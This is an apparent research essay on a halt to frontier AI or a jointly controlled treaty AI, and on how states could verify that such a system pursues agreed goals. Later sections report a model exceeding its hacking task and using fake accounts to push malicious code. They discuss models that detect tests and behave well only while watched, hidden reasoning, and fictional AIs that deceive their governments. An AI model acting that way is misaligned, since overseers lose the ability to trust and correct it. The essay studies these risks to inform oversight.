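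Models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations have not caused a catastrophe, so a dangerous AI may require more computing than that. If it would take 100 times as much today, it would fit under the draft's limit after 5.1 years instead of 2.6.

### What a ban on research would have to achieve

Yudkowsky is therefore right about an agreement that limits only computing. MIRI's draft is meant to satisfy his condition by also restricting research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

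Enhancing human researchers might take roughly 30 years. If the halt has to last that long, efficiency would have to improve by less than 17 percent a year to keep a result that now takes 10²⁶ operations above the 10²⁴ limit, because 17 percent annual growth multiplies efficiency by slightly more than 100 over 30 years. Efficiency currently improves by about 500 percent a year.

Restricting computing would itself slow research, because researchers need it for experiments. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research computing. After accounting for growth in C, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas METR guessed 80 percent.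 He concludes that this supports rules restricting research computing.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate such a restriction with a company that cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing. In Tadepalli's model, progress would continue at 58 percent of its old speed if labour stayed the same, or at 30 percent if AI agents supplied all the labour and the company cut them by the same proportion. If the whole industry did this, the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to between 1.7-fold and 2.8-fold. This would be a substantial slowdown, but still far too little for a 30-year halt.

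Dean and Larsen also explain how to verify a slowdown. Each company would log all its computing jobs, classify them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of its computing allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the allocation.

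A complete ban would require checks on people too. MIRI's team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Governments could interview these staff, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Governments might also pay them to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

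AI agents weaken this approach, because a secret project that runs thousands of them needs fewer people. When MIRI's team wrote the draft, existing models did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors would mainly have had to check that nobody trained new ones. The team warned that once an AI could substantially automate AI research, states would have to control the use of existing models too. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of some research tasks on their own, so an agreement signed now would probably need those controls from the start. The controls would be more intrusive than checks on training, because inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do.

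If Patel and Han's results hold for larger models, a ban also has to cover the collection and filtering of training data, which is difficult because much of this work resembles ordinary commercial work. The draft does count data methods among those that need approval for larger runs. But one leaked dataset could give a secret project the benefit of years of such work without any research of its own.

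### Whether governments would agree

MIRI's team acknowledges that the political will for an agreement does not exist yet. A halt would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, imposing costs on industry and creating surveillance powers that governments could abuse. The team considers these drawbacks acceptable even if the chance of extinction is only 10 percent. It also proposes a staged version that starts with transparency measures, so that governments can begin before they are ready for the whole agreement.

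The failure to ban gain-of-function research, which sceptics cited in 2022, is a reason to doubt that governments will ever be ready, although one of those sceptics later partly conceded the point. But the comparison concerns only political will, and enforcement may be easier for AI. Advanced AI requires thousands of chips from a handful of factories, while a laboratory that alters viruses uses much the same equipment as any other biology laboratory. A more hopeful precedent from biology is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines that prohibited certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. However, they gave up only a few experiments, whereas a halt would end the main research programme of some of the world's most valuable companies.

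### What companies and governments committed to in 2026

None of the year's best-known initiatives commits anyone to a halt. In July, employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which may have pressured their employers but could not bind them. In September, Amodei used the same phrase for his three-step plan. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

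Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a good objection to the United States halting alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that also binds China, if inspections work. His other reasons are AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, which MIRI disputes. He wants legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

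Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These are real sacrifices, but they don't oblige Anthropic to delay later models, or its competitors to delay at all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can keep improving its algorithms.

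Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals but thinks Amodei's standard of safety is still woefully inadequate. He objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this leads other companies to race too.

Pachocki, of OpenAI, proposed a different kind of limit in November. Companies would measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a common limit until the company was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Unlike a limit on operations, this one would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient, because it applies to the result of pretraining. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models skills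 such as solving science problems and writing code. A developer could therefore keep making its models more capable without passing the limit. So far this is a proposal, and each company would decide for itself whether to adopt it.

Governments have promised even less. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera,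 *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but his appeal doesn't oblige any country to negotiate.

Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This step is less prominent but closer to what MIRI's team has in mind. The team lists such hotlines, along with locating the world's AI chips, among the measures governments could take before any agreement.

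## What states would negotiate about the system's objectives

States that don't trust a halt to last could instead agree to build one powerful AI that protects them all. They are far from such an agreement. In May 2026 the leaders of the United States and China agreed only to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). But many of the political questions about a shared system don't depend on how it works, so governments could start on them now.

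### The terms

Even if engineers could make the AI pursue any objective the states chose, the states would have to settle at least seven things:

- What the system is for. It might only prevent anyone from building a superintelligence that could kill everyone, or it might also prevent wars and pandemics.
- What it may not do, even to complete its task. For example, states might let it switch off a data centre but not read diplomatic messages or cut power to a hospital.
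- What triggers action. It might shut down a data centre when it is 60 percent sure of an illegal training run, or only after inspectors have confirmed one.
- Who can command it, stop it or change its instructions, and how many of them have to agree.
- How long the mandate lasts, and what happens to the system afterward.
- Who gets the benefits. An AI that can police the world's computers can probably also design medicines and weapons.
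- What it may do to states that never agreed to it.

A decision on one of these terms can undermine another. Each member will want a switch that stops the system, in case the others turn it against them. But a member that plans to build a forbidden AI could shut the system down first, so each switch is also a veto on enforcement. If ten states each have a switch and a 3 percent chance per year of using it for a bad reason, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 26 percent. As a compromise, any state could pause the system on its own for two days, and a majority would have to agree to keep it off for longer.

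Joint command has been hard to arrange even for simpler weapons. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) recounts how American international lawyers met in 1944 to discuss an internationalised air force that a world council could send immediately against any aggressor. Enthusiasm had waned within months, by the Dumbarton Oaks conference that planned the United Nations.

An expiry date protects members from a badly written mandate, but as the date approaches, each member has a reason to prepare secretly for the day after it. A permanent mandate removes that incentive but locks in any mistakes in the text. Agreements often end early anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed American and Chinese agreement on AI, notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

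Most states would probably not take part in the talks, although the system would act on their territory and its mistakes could harm them. The founders could offer them money, access to AI or a promise not to interfere in their politics. None of these amounts to consent, but a government that receives something has less reason to hide chips from the system.

### Narrow and broad mandates

States would find it easier to agree on a narrow mandate, which would tell the AI only to stop dangerous AI, than on a broad one, which would tell it to pursue everyone's interests. Governments that disagree about religion, property and elections can still agree that they don't want a rogue AI to kill them.

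It is also easier to specify, though still difficult. Somebody has to define dangerous AI and update the definition as new algorithms appear. The American plan for controlling atomic energy faced a similar problem. Bernard Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless nuclear work was "not hard and fast", and wanted the treaty to provide for constant revision. An earlier version of the plan would have supplied countries with "denatured" nuclear material, which people at the time believed could not be used for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that making such material is technically impossible. A treaty that permanently exempted some kind of AI as harmless might repeat the error.

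The AI would need limits on its methods too, because the surest way to prevent dangerous AI is to destroy every computer. States would also have to settle borderline cases, such as whether stopping an army from seizing a chip factory counts as preventing dangerous AI. If it counts, the system would be acting as a military alliance, but if it doesn't, an aggressor could take the factory first and build the AI later.

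States could abuse a narrow mandate mainly through its definitions, for instance by having a rival's air-defence software classified as dangerous. But abuse of a narrow mandate is fairly easy to recognise. If a system meant to stop rogue AI starts setting taxes, everyone can see that it has exceeded its mandate. Under a broad mandate, the system's operators could defend almost anything as being in everyone's interest.

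States would also have to decide whose interests count, which could be awkward. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a committee of executives and officials controls the leading American AI. The members ask whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, whether each of them should have equal weight, and what balancing interests would mean. They mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing matters.

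A broad mandate does give states a positive reason to join. It also at least addresses what should happen once the rivals are gone, which Cederborg thought people might fight over. A narrow mandate leaves that decision to whoever is powerful at the time.

The AI Futures Project's newer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, gives the AI a narrow role at the end. According to Astral Codex Ten, people would hand over the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, once they were very certain that their AIs were aligned. Presidents and party leaders would still set policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for somebody attempting a coup. To do this, the AI would have to judge who the legitimate leader was, a question over which people sometimes fight civil wars.

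### How the states would divide the gains

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how two parties should divide what they gain by cooperating. Without an agreement, the parties get a and b, and the pair (a, b) is called the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the split (x, y) that maximises the product of their gains, (x − a)(y − b). If the total to divide is 1, each party receives its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted.

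Suppose a stronger state would get 0.4 without an agreement and a weaker one would get 0.1. An agreement adds 0.5. If they split that gain equally, the stronger state ends up with 0.65 and the weaker one with 0.35. Splitting the total equally would give the stronger state only 0.1 more than it could get alone.

Now suppose that failing to agree means a race with a 50 percent chance of ruin, and that ruin leaves both states with nothing. The disagreement point halves to (0.2, 0.05), and the split becomes 0.575 and 0.425. The weaker state does better because the difference between the states' fallbacks falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and in this model the difference between their shares always equals the difference between their fallbacks. If ruin were certain, both fallbacks would be zero and the states would divide the gains equally.

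The danger has this effect on the bargain only if the states believe in it, and they may not believe equally.

| Who thinks a race has a 50% chance of ruin | Disagreement point | Stronger state's share | Weaker state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Both | (0.2, 0.05) | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| Only the stronger | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Only the weaker | (0.4, 0.05) | 0.675 | 0.325 |

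A state therefore gets better terms if it hides its own fear and frightens the other side, which discourages the honest discussion of the risk that the two governments need. The last row resembles a moment in *AI 2027* when China's leader, who has seen evidence that the AIs may be misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. The American company's leaders ask the president why the country should stop when it is winning, and the race continues.

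Real governments may be closer together. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the two countries' worries about highly autonomous AI converge, even though their vocabulary and laws differ. But governments that share a worry may still disagree about how likely it is, and one that puts the risk at 5 percent will bargain very differently from one that puts it at 50 percent.

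States can also bluff about their fallbacks. If the weaker state in the example persuades the other that it could get 0.2 alone instead of 0.1, its share rises from 0.35 to 0.4. It could also improve its real fallback by speeding up its own AI programme during the talks, which would make the race more dangerous for both.

Fear makes states more likely to agree, even to a bad deal. With the disagreement point at (0.2, 0.05), the states expect a combined value of only 0.25 if the talks fail. They would rationally accept any joint system with a higher expected value, including one with a 70 percent chance of ruining them both. A frightened negotiator therefore has reason to settle, before the situation becomes desperate, how much testing the system needs.

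### Serving states that disagree about the facts

Under a broad mandate, each state's share depends on how much weight the AI gives to that state's interests. The economist John Harsanyi recommended maximising a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each party. The states could bargain over the weights, w₁ and w₂, and leave the AI to maximise the sum.

This works if the states share the same beliefs about the world, but not if they differ. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, five years before he wrote about pivotal processes, imagined two nations deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI together. He asked which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one nation without being worse for the other. He proved that the AI has to do two things:

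- When it estimates how good an action is for a nation, it has to use that nation's own beliefs.
- Each time it observes something, it has to multiply each nation's weight by the probability which that nation's beliefs gave to the observation.

The nation that predicted better therefore gains influence over what the AI pursues as well as what it believes. Suppose the two nations start with equal weights, and the AI observes something that one had considered 90 percent likely and the other 30 percent. Their weights become 0.45 and 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to add up to 1.

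Critch illustrates why with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob gives the same chance to green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If they agree, in effect, to bet on the color, so that Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

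A robot with fixed equal weights would split the cake whatever colour it saw, because splitting scores 20 and giving everything to one person scores 15. A robot with shifting weights gives Alice a weight of 0.9 after seeing red, so giving her the whole cake scores 27, more than the 20 for splitting it.

#### Would states accept shifting weights?

Both states might like the rule when they sign. For example, one might expect a serious rogue-AI incident in the system's first year with 90 percent probability and the other with 30 percent. The first state's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 if the incident happened and fall to 0.125 if it didn't. Using its own probabilities, each state expects its own weight to average about 0.69 after the year.

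At least one state will be disappointed. After three surprises like the first, the losing state's weight falls below 4 percent. Its government would have to tell its citizens that the system now mostly serves a foreign power because their own experts made poor forecasts. The state will probably shut the system down if it still has a switch to do so, and it may never have signed an agreement that didn't give it one.

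The rule also rewards cheating. A state that had predicted an incident could stage one, or feed the system false evidence of one. States might also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate their fallbacks, and Critch lists both as unsolved problems. His proof assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, but states use intelligence agencies partly to keep rivals from learning what they know. If one state has secret evidence of hidden data centres, the other would do better to buy that evidence than to bet against it.

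A Pareto optimal policy can still be unfair. Critch notes that serving one nation and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal. The states have to bargain over the starting weights, and the weights they choose have to leave both better off than they would be without an agreement.

States would therefore probably reject the full rule. They might accept a limited version in which neither state's weight could fall below, say, 40 percent. This would give up some of the gains both expect from betting, but neither state would risk much on its forecasts. Under a narrow mandate, they could apply the rule to something less sensitive, such as whose suspicions get more of next year's inspections.

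### The Baruch Plan

States have tried once to put a potentially world-ending technology under shared control. In March 1946 a group of American experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own all the world's uranium and do all dangerous nuclear work. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The financier Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version in June.

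Baruch wanted the authority to be the world's leader in atomic knowledge. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that it understood them well enough to notice when somebody was making them secretly. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI capable of protecting the world must be powerful enough to threaten it. In 1946, however, the dangerous capability would have belonged to an organisation with human staff, whereas an AI might have its own goals.

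#### Who goes first

Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only after an adequate system of inspection and punishment was working. It would give up its secrets in stages.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in this order of steps. An early stage was a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, which would have revealed some of the Soviet Union's most valuable secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. The Americans could then have walked away. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium supplies, and that his government was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

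Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months. Only the United States had any, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

States negotiating over AI would face the same problem with data centres. The first state to declare where its chips are also gives its rival a list of targets for sabotage. Simultaneous steps help only if the states agree on what counts as an equal step. A state with five times as many chips as its rival may want both to shut down the same fraction, while the rival wants both to end up with the same number.

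#### Vetoes and punishment

Baruch listed five kinds of violation, including seizing one of the authority's plants, and wanted states to fix the penalties in advance. He insisted that none of the five great powers could use its UN veto to escape punishment. He thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, so there would be no time for long discussions. Gromyko's proposal kept the veto and left penalties to each country's own laws.

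The veto became the centre of the dispute, although Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably strategically worthless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could ultimately only threaten war, which they could do without a vote. Baruch had also stressed the veto so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise. A powerful treaty AI might make the veto matter more, because the AI could act against a violator within minutes, without any army's cooperation. States would then be bargaining over who actually controls the punishment.

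On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The abstentions amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

#### What the comparison can support

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. By mid-1946 the American government had lost any hope it had for the talks and was continuing them mostly for propaganda. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully but weren't necessarily convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans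 would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival.

They also warn that this is a single case and that AI differs from it. Private companies build AI, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are less visible than a destroyed city. More bombs add little once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. These differences mostly make an agreement on AI harder.

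On the other hand, a misaligned AI could kill the people who built it, unlike an atomic bomb, which doesn't choose its own targets. If both governments accept this, they have more to gain from a deal than governments did in 1946, because the outcome without one is worse.

The Soviets reportedly saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's conclusion that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a different lesson, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. States did agree to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which was much weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed.

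### Proposals for a joint AI project

Several people have recently revived the idea of shared control. Rufo Guerreschi leads a coalition that campaigns for a treaty between the United States and China, explicitly modelled on the Baruch Plan. The most specific proposal about voting is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that includes a draft treaty. The proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after an organisation that states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

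The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, "for the benefit of all humanity". No member could train an AI with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved the training and checked that the AI could not meaningfully automate AI research. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse.

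Votes depend on shares. The United States would own 52 percent and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that neither join nor build frontier AI would receive 10 percent, half divided equally and half by population. If about 195 countries qualified, India would get about 35 times as much as Iceland, although it has thousands of times as many people. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent.

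A simple majority would decide most things, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, including what limits to place on the AI's objectives, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Those limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could block a major decision.

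The second condition, the founders' agreement, matters because the United States could hold over two-thirds of the votes by itself. Only countries can vote, so if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percent that carried votes, or 67.5 percent of the vote. The draft treaty text includes only the two-thirds requirement and omits the founders' agreement, so as written it might let the United States choose the AI's objectives alone.

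Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the rules. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Members would replace this arrangement with a definitive one within five years of achieving AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then their fallbacks would have changed, and the United States would have a strong one because half the data centres would be on its soil.

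The other founders could improve their terms before signing. Forethought suggests they form a coalition first, and lists threats they could make, such as withholding the Dutch machines needed to make advanced chips. In Nash's terms, such threats would worsen the American fallback, which is what the United States could expect without a deal.

In Plan A, by contrast, the United States and China take part as equals. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this plan rather than predicting it. The two governments would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Existing companies would still train the AIs, but in data centres that both countries inspect.

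| Decision | Intelsat for AGI | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI may become | The project, usually by simple majority | The United States and China, which raise a common ceiling together |
| What the AI should pursue | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders set the limits | Probably each country or company for its own AIs, which then bargain over conflicts |
| Who may use it | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Everyone in the world has access |
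| What other states decide | They can buy votes, or take a share of the profits without one | They are observers with almost no vote, but share the benefits |

Each plan could fail if a major power refused to join. Intelsat for AGI would probably begin without China, which might keep racing. Plan A gives China an equal position, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept because an enforced tie is better than losing. But an American government that believes it is winning would have the same reason to refuse as the American government in *AI 2027*.

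The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model in which people and governments around the world, including rivals, could buy shares in a company that builds AGI. A shareholder's votes might not match its share of the profits. In his illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. If founders kept 1 percent of the shares as the thousand-vote kind and everyone else held the one-vote kind, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. With so little voting power, a rival state might accept shares as an investment but would be unlikely to see them as protection.

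### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China build an AI called Consensus-1 to keep the peace, and it goes wrong in a different way in each.

In the first ending, the shared AI has a broad mandate. By 2029 both countries have superintelligent AIs and huge arsenals, and they agree to replace their AIs with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two old AIs propose the idea and design Consensus-1 together, supposedly so that each can check the other's work. International monitors watch America replace its old AI, and China follows a similar procedure. The governments chose a reasonable objective, but they relied on the old AIs to implement it, and both were secretly misaligned. The old AIs instead built Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between their own goals, and in 2030 it kills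 almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the second ending, Consensus-1 has a narrower mandate. It only has to enforce a treaty, and that duty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. The American AI is aligned with its American masters, but the Chinese AI doesn't care about China and secretly offers to betray its own government. The two AIs quickly divide the resources of space according to each side's power, by a process resembling a game-theoretic calculation. Nash's solution would suit these negotiators well, but China is no longer represented in the negotiation.

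The AIs then write a second, generous treaty for the public. China believes that Consensus-1 will enforce this decoy, while the White House knows the real terms. Both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1 or other AIs that comply with the treaty. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips enforce the treaty, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war. Around 2030, China's AIs sabotage its government's attempt to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup removes the Communist Party. A world government follows, nominally under the UN but obviously controlled by the United States.

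The story is fiction, so it only illustrates how such an agreement could fail. But it shows that a narrow mandate doesn't protect a state that can't read the instructions the machine will actually follow. It also shows a drawback of making the mandate permanent. China gave up the power to retrain Consensus-1 so that America couldn't cheat by retraining it either. With an expiry date, or a rule that both governments together could change the system, China could at least have demanded a new negotiation, though it might still not have known that it needed one.

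## Checking that the system pursues the agreed objectives

A state that can't inspect a shared system has to trust what its partners say the system will do. The earlier bargaining example shows how much trust this requires. When neither state feared ruin, the stronger one expected 0.65 with an agreement and 0.4 without one. If a rigged system would leave it with nothing, it should sign only when it thinks the system is more than 62 percent likely to be the agreed one. For the weaker state, which expected 0.35 with an agreement and 0.1 without one, the threshold is 29 percent. If both states think a race has an even chance of ending in ruin, the thresholds fall to 35 percent for the stronger state and 12 percent for the weaker one.

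Each party needs answers to four separate questions.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Who needs access | What the access exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the written specification the agreed one? | Matching copies of the text, training examples and scoring rules | Lawyers and engineers from every party | What triggers enforcement, which helps a cheater avoid it |
| Did the developers train the system on it? | Records of the training run, and repeats of parts of it | Inspectors, or hardware that both sides trust | Data, algorithms and computing capacity |
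| Did training instil it? | Behaviour in tests, written reasoning and internal activity | Testers with the finished model | The test questions, and perhaps the model itself |
| Is the same system running? | Signed statements from the hardware, or repeated runs | Inspectors wherever the system runs | What each party uses the system for |

### The written specification

The parties can easily check that their copies are identical. Each party computes a hash of its copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and checks that it matches the other parties' hashes.

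Agreeing on what the specification includes is harder. A treaty might forbid the system to cut power to hospitals, but the developers also have to write examples and scoring rules, which determine what the system does when a hospital has a data centre in its basement. Parties that compare only the treaty text leave such cases to whoever writes the examples. There may be millions of examples, so officials would have to read a random sample or rely on AI to review them.

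### The training run

Anyone can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the two versions bit for bit. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains why this fails for AI models. Training involves randomness, so repeating it produces a different model even if nobody has tampered with the original. Outsiders therefore can't detect tampering by looking for a mismatch, and have to check how the developers carried out the training.

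One way to check how a system was trained is to keep a signed record of the data, settings and results. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system for this, but so far it handles only fairly simple tasks with tables and images. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that goes further, in which an auditor repeats parts of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The developer records hashes of the model's state during fine-tuning. The auditor picks some layers of the network and a stretch of training, confirms that the stored data match the hashes, redoes the calculation and compares the results. The comparison has to tolerate small numerical differences, so a dishonest developer might try to hide changes within that tolerance.

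The repeat takes place in a secure enclave. This hardware encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and it signs a statement of which software it is running. The auditor can get an answer without obtaining the developer's data and algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this kind of technology potentially very useful for treaties. But commercial enclaves are built to protect cloud customers, not to resist a state that could take the chips apart in its own laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between commercial enclaves and ones that could withstand an attack by a state is still substantial, though narrowing.

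*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes special chips that could show that a training run met agreed requirements without revealing its technical details. If these chips were scarce, states might use them only to test the finished model, leaving the training itself unverified.

### Whether training worked

Even an honest record of the right training doesn't show what the system learned, because it may have acquired a different objective that earned the same scores. Testers can look for signs of a different objective in the system's behaviour, but a system that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

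Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, a figure also reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's guidelines allow Claude to say that it thinks it is being tested, as long as it behaves the same either way, so the suspicion isn't in itself a sign of disloyalty.

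It is less clear how much the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how strongly this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

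An incident with an earlier model, Mythos 5, led to a dispute over this point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise with internet access in which the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. Rival governments would find it even harder to agree on such a question.

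Running more tests helps catch a disloyal system if it is impatient. Suppose it behaves well in the 96 percent of cases where it suspects a test and misbehaves in 80 percent of the others. It would fail 3.2 percent of tests and have only about a 4 percent chance of passing 100 in a row. A patient system could pass them all by waiting for an opportunity that nobody can stage convincingly, such as actual control of both countries' missiles. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports disagreement among the 25 experts interviewed about whether staged temptations provide meaningful evidence.

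#### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Outsiders can currently test unreleased models only if the developer lets them. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. A treaty would have to give outside testers a right to access unreleased models.

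The developer would still want to stop anyone from copying the model, and the testers would still want to stop the developer from training it on their questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues tried out a solution in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), using a small commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google sent the encrypted model into a secure enclave, outside evaluators sent in their encrypted questions, and only overall results came out. Each side could also hide parts of its code, because the enclave limited the hidden parts to approved functions that couldn't send data out.

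The method requires trust that the chipmaker and the cloud company won't collude. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and the AI chip came from Nvidia, so China would have to trust American companies a great deal to accept the same arrangement. The enclave also hides the questions only from the developer, not from the model, which may detect that it is being tested.

#### Reading the model's reasoning and internal activity

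Testers could instead look at how the system reaches its decisions. The easiest way is to read the reasoning it writes down, but models can increasingly reason without writing anything. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without showing any working, solve problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take those students about six minutes.

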